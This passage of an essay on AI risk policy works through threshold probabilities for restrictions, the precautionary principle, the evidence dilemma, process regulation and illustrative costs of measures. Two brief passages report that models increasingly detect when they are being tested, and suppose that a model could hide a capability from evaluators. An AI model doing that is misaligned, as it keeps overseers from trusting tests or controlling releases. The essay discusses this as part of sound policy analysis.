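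Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which affects *r*, the share of the risk that a restriction removes. Suppose a rule has a 60 percent chance of halving the risk and a 40 percent chance of raising it by half. On average it removes only 10 percent of the risk, so with *M* equal to 1,000*F* the threshold rises from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. If the two chances were equal, the rule would remove no risk on average, and no probability of catastrophe could justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor left their argument that restrictions increase risk to a later essay, and anyone who makes that prediction has to support it too.

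Instead of restrictions, they recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Such policies are easy to defend because anyone can support them. But a government that adopted only these policies would act exactly as if it knew the risk was zero. It would never accept a loss in exchange for protection against a catastrophe, the way a family pays for fire insurance. A reader of the essay similarly asked whether policies shouldn't also do more good than harm if the risk is high.

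### The precautionary principle

Many environmental laws and treaties include some version of the *precautionary principle*, which concerns how to act on a danger before science has settled whether it is real. The weaker version holds only that uncertainty is not a good reason to postpone protection. The 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, applies this to threats of serious or irreversible damage and to cost-effective measures. This version is consistent with the threshold formula, under which action can be justified at almost any probability if the stakes are high enough. In the stronger version, uncertainty about a serious danger is itself a reason to act.

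The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the stronger version of the precautionary principle forbids everything. Precautions carry risks too, so if an unproven risk is reason enough not to act, it is also reason enough not to take the precaution. In the United States, for example, nitrites were used in bacon and ham to prevent botulism, a dangerous food poisoning, but in the 1970s scientists found that they can form chemicals known to cause cancer. A strict precautionary principle would have forbidden both allowing nitrites and banning them. According to Hansen and Tickner, regulators instead made producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year, tests of nearly all bacon no longer confirmed the harmful chemicals. Regulators found this solution by comparing both dangers and looking for a third option.

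In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to say when extreme caution does make sense. He borrows from John Rawls the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and applies it only under these conditions:

- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
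- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic possibilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against restrictions on the grounds that nobody can estimate the risk from AI. If they are right, Gardiner's first condition for caution is met. The second condition, that people care little about the gains they would give up, is much harder to meet. A person with an incurable disease may care a great deal about what advanced AI could add to medicine. Restrictions must also guarantee an acceptable minimum, which they can't do if they might themselves lead to disaster. The fourth condition, that the threat be realistic, excludes Pascal's mugger, but much of the disagreement about AI is over whether losing control of it is realistic.

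Other philosophers doubt that precaution needs these conditions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices in navigation, taken together, match our intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's single principle does, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that precaution is better justified by *risk-avoidance*, which means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when we know their probabilities. In a simple version, someone who gives a catastrophe double weight should act at about half the usual probability. This makes caution a matter of degree, but it still requires a starting probability.

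### The evidence dilemma

Governments deciding whether to act on warnings about AI face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the *evidence dilemma*. AI is improving quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

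Whether to wait depends on how soon the harm could come and how much people would learn in the meantime. Suppose a warning has a 1 percent chance of being true and *M* is again 1,000*F*. A government can act now, or study the question for a year and then act unless the study rules out the danger. If the danger is not real, the study has a 50 percent chance of ruling it out, which would save the government *F*. If the danger is real, the study never rules it out, but the catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening during the year.

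- Waiting saves about 0.99 × 0.5 × *F*, or about half of *F*.
- Waiting costs about 0.01 × 0.10 × 1,000*F*, or about *F*.

The government should act now. If the chance of catastrophe within the year were 1 percent instead of 10, the expected loss from waiting would be only a tenth of *F*, and the government should study first. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about waiting if they differ on when the catastrophe might happen.

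Evidence doesn't always accumulate with time either. Bengio and colleagues report that testing AI before release has become harder because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies added these safeguards without proof of danger, and doing so was less drastic than withholding the models.

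Casper and colleagues propose that governments choose rules that produce the missing evidence. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules.

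Their 15 proposed measures include registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, the European Union had at least part of 14 in place in February 2025, and Britain had one. They note that without such measures, companies have a reason not to write down the dangers they know about, because lawyers warn them that such documents can help the other side in court.

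Some of the people Casper and colleagues criticise would also vary the standard of evidence. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues, asks for a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy", which leaves room for a lower standard for less committal measures. Casper and colleagues object that the proposals are too vague to carry out, and that five of the 17 authors had industry ties the article did not disclose.

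Casper and colleagues consider the disadvantages of a registration rule practically negligible. That may be true of registration, but outside assessments and regular reports would take a larger share of income from small companies than from large ones. Critics also worry that information gathered under mild rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive, which is the purpose of collecting evidence. Their reply is convincing as long as policymakers read the evidence fairly and would also drop the rules if the evidence was reassuring.

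### Different thresholds for different measures

*F* and *r* depend on the measure, so the evidence about AI may be strong enough to justify one measure but not another. The table gives invented costs for four measures against a catastrophe that would cost $1,000 trillion, roughly nine years of the world's economic output. Each threshold is the measure's cost divided by the expected saving if the warning is true.

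| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and incident reports | $10 billion | 1% | 0.1% |
| Outside tests before every major release | $100 billion | 5% | 0.2% |
| Licences for the largest models | $2 trillion | 20% | 1% |
| A worldwide halt for ten years | $50 trillion | 50% | 10% |

With these numbers, the median sceptic, whose estimate is 0.12 percent, should support only registration, while the median concerned participant, whose estimate is 20 percent, should support any of the four measures. Someone whose estimate is one in a million should reject them all, unless the measures have other benefits. For example, incident reports might help companies prevent ordinary fraud and break-ins. If that were worth more than $10 billion, reporting would be worthwhile even if AI could never cause a catastrophe.

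A low price doesn't justify a measure that removes too little risk. If the $10 billion scheme removed only a thousandth of 1 percent of the risk, it would not be worth buying for that purpose even if catastrophe were certain. A government that already has licences should judge the halt by what it would add to them. The halt would cost $48 trillion more and remove another 30 percent of the risk, which raises its threshold from 10 percent to 16 percent.

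People will disagree about every figure in the table. If the halt cost $5 trillion, its threshold would be 1 percent. If counting the lives lost or future generations made the catastrophe ten times as bad, every threshold would fall to a tenth of its value. But people would then be arguing about the cost and effect of a particular measure, which they can sometimes study, as well as about the probability of extinction.

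Measures that are hard to undo need more evidence than their immediate harm suggests. If a rule expires after a year unless lawmakers renew it, a false alarm means losing one year of the restricted activity's benefits, whereas a treaty that nobody can leave could mean losing decades of them. Inaction can be irreversible too. A company that delays publishing an open model can still publish it next year, but once people have downloaded the model, the company can't get it back. While the danger is uncertain, this is a reason to prefer a short delay, even for someone who expects the model to prove harmless.

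Some AI companies try to set thresholds in advance through *if-then commitments*, in which they specify which dangerous capability would lead them to add safeguards or stop a release. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated documents on managing such risks in 2025. These commitments make it harder for a company to raise the threshold just when a profitable model reaches it, though most are voluntary and a company can rewrite its own document. They also depend on reliable tests, because if a model can detect testing and hide a capability, it may cross the threshold without the company finding out.
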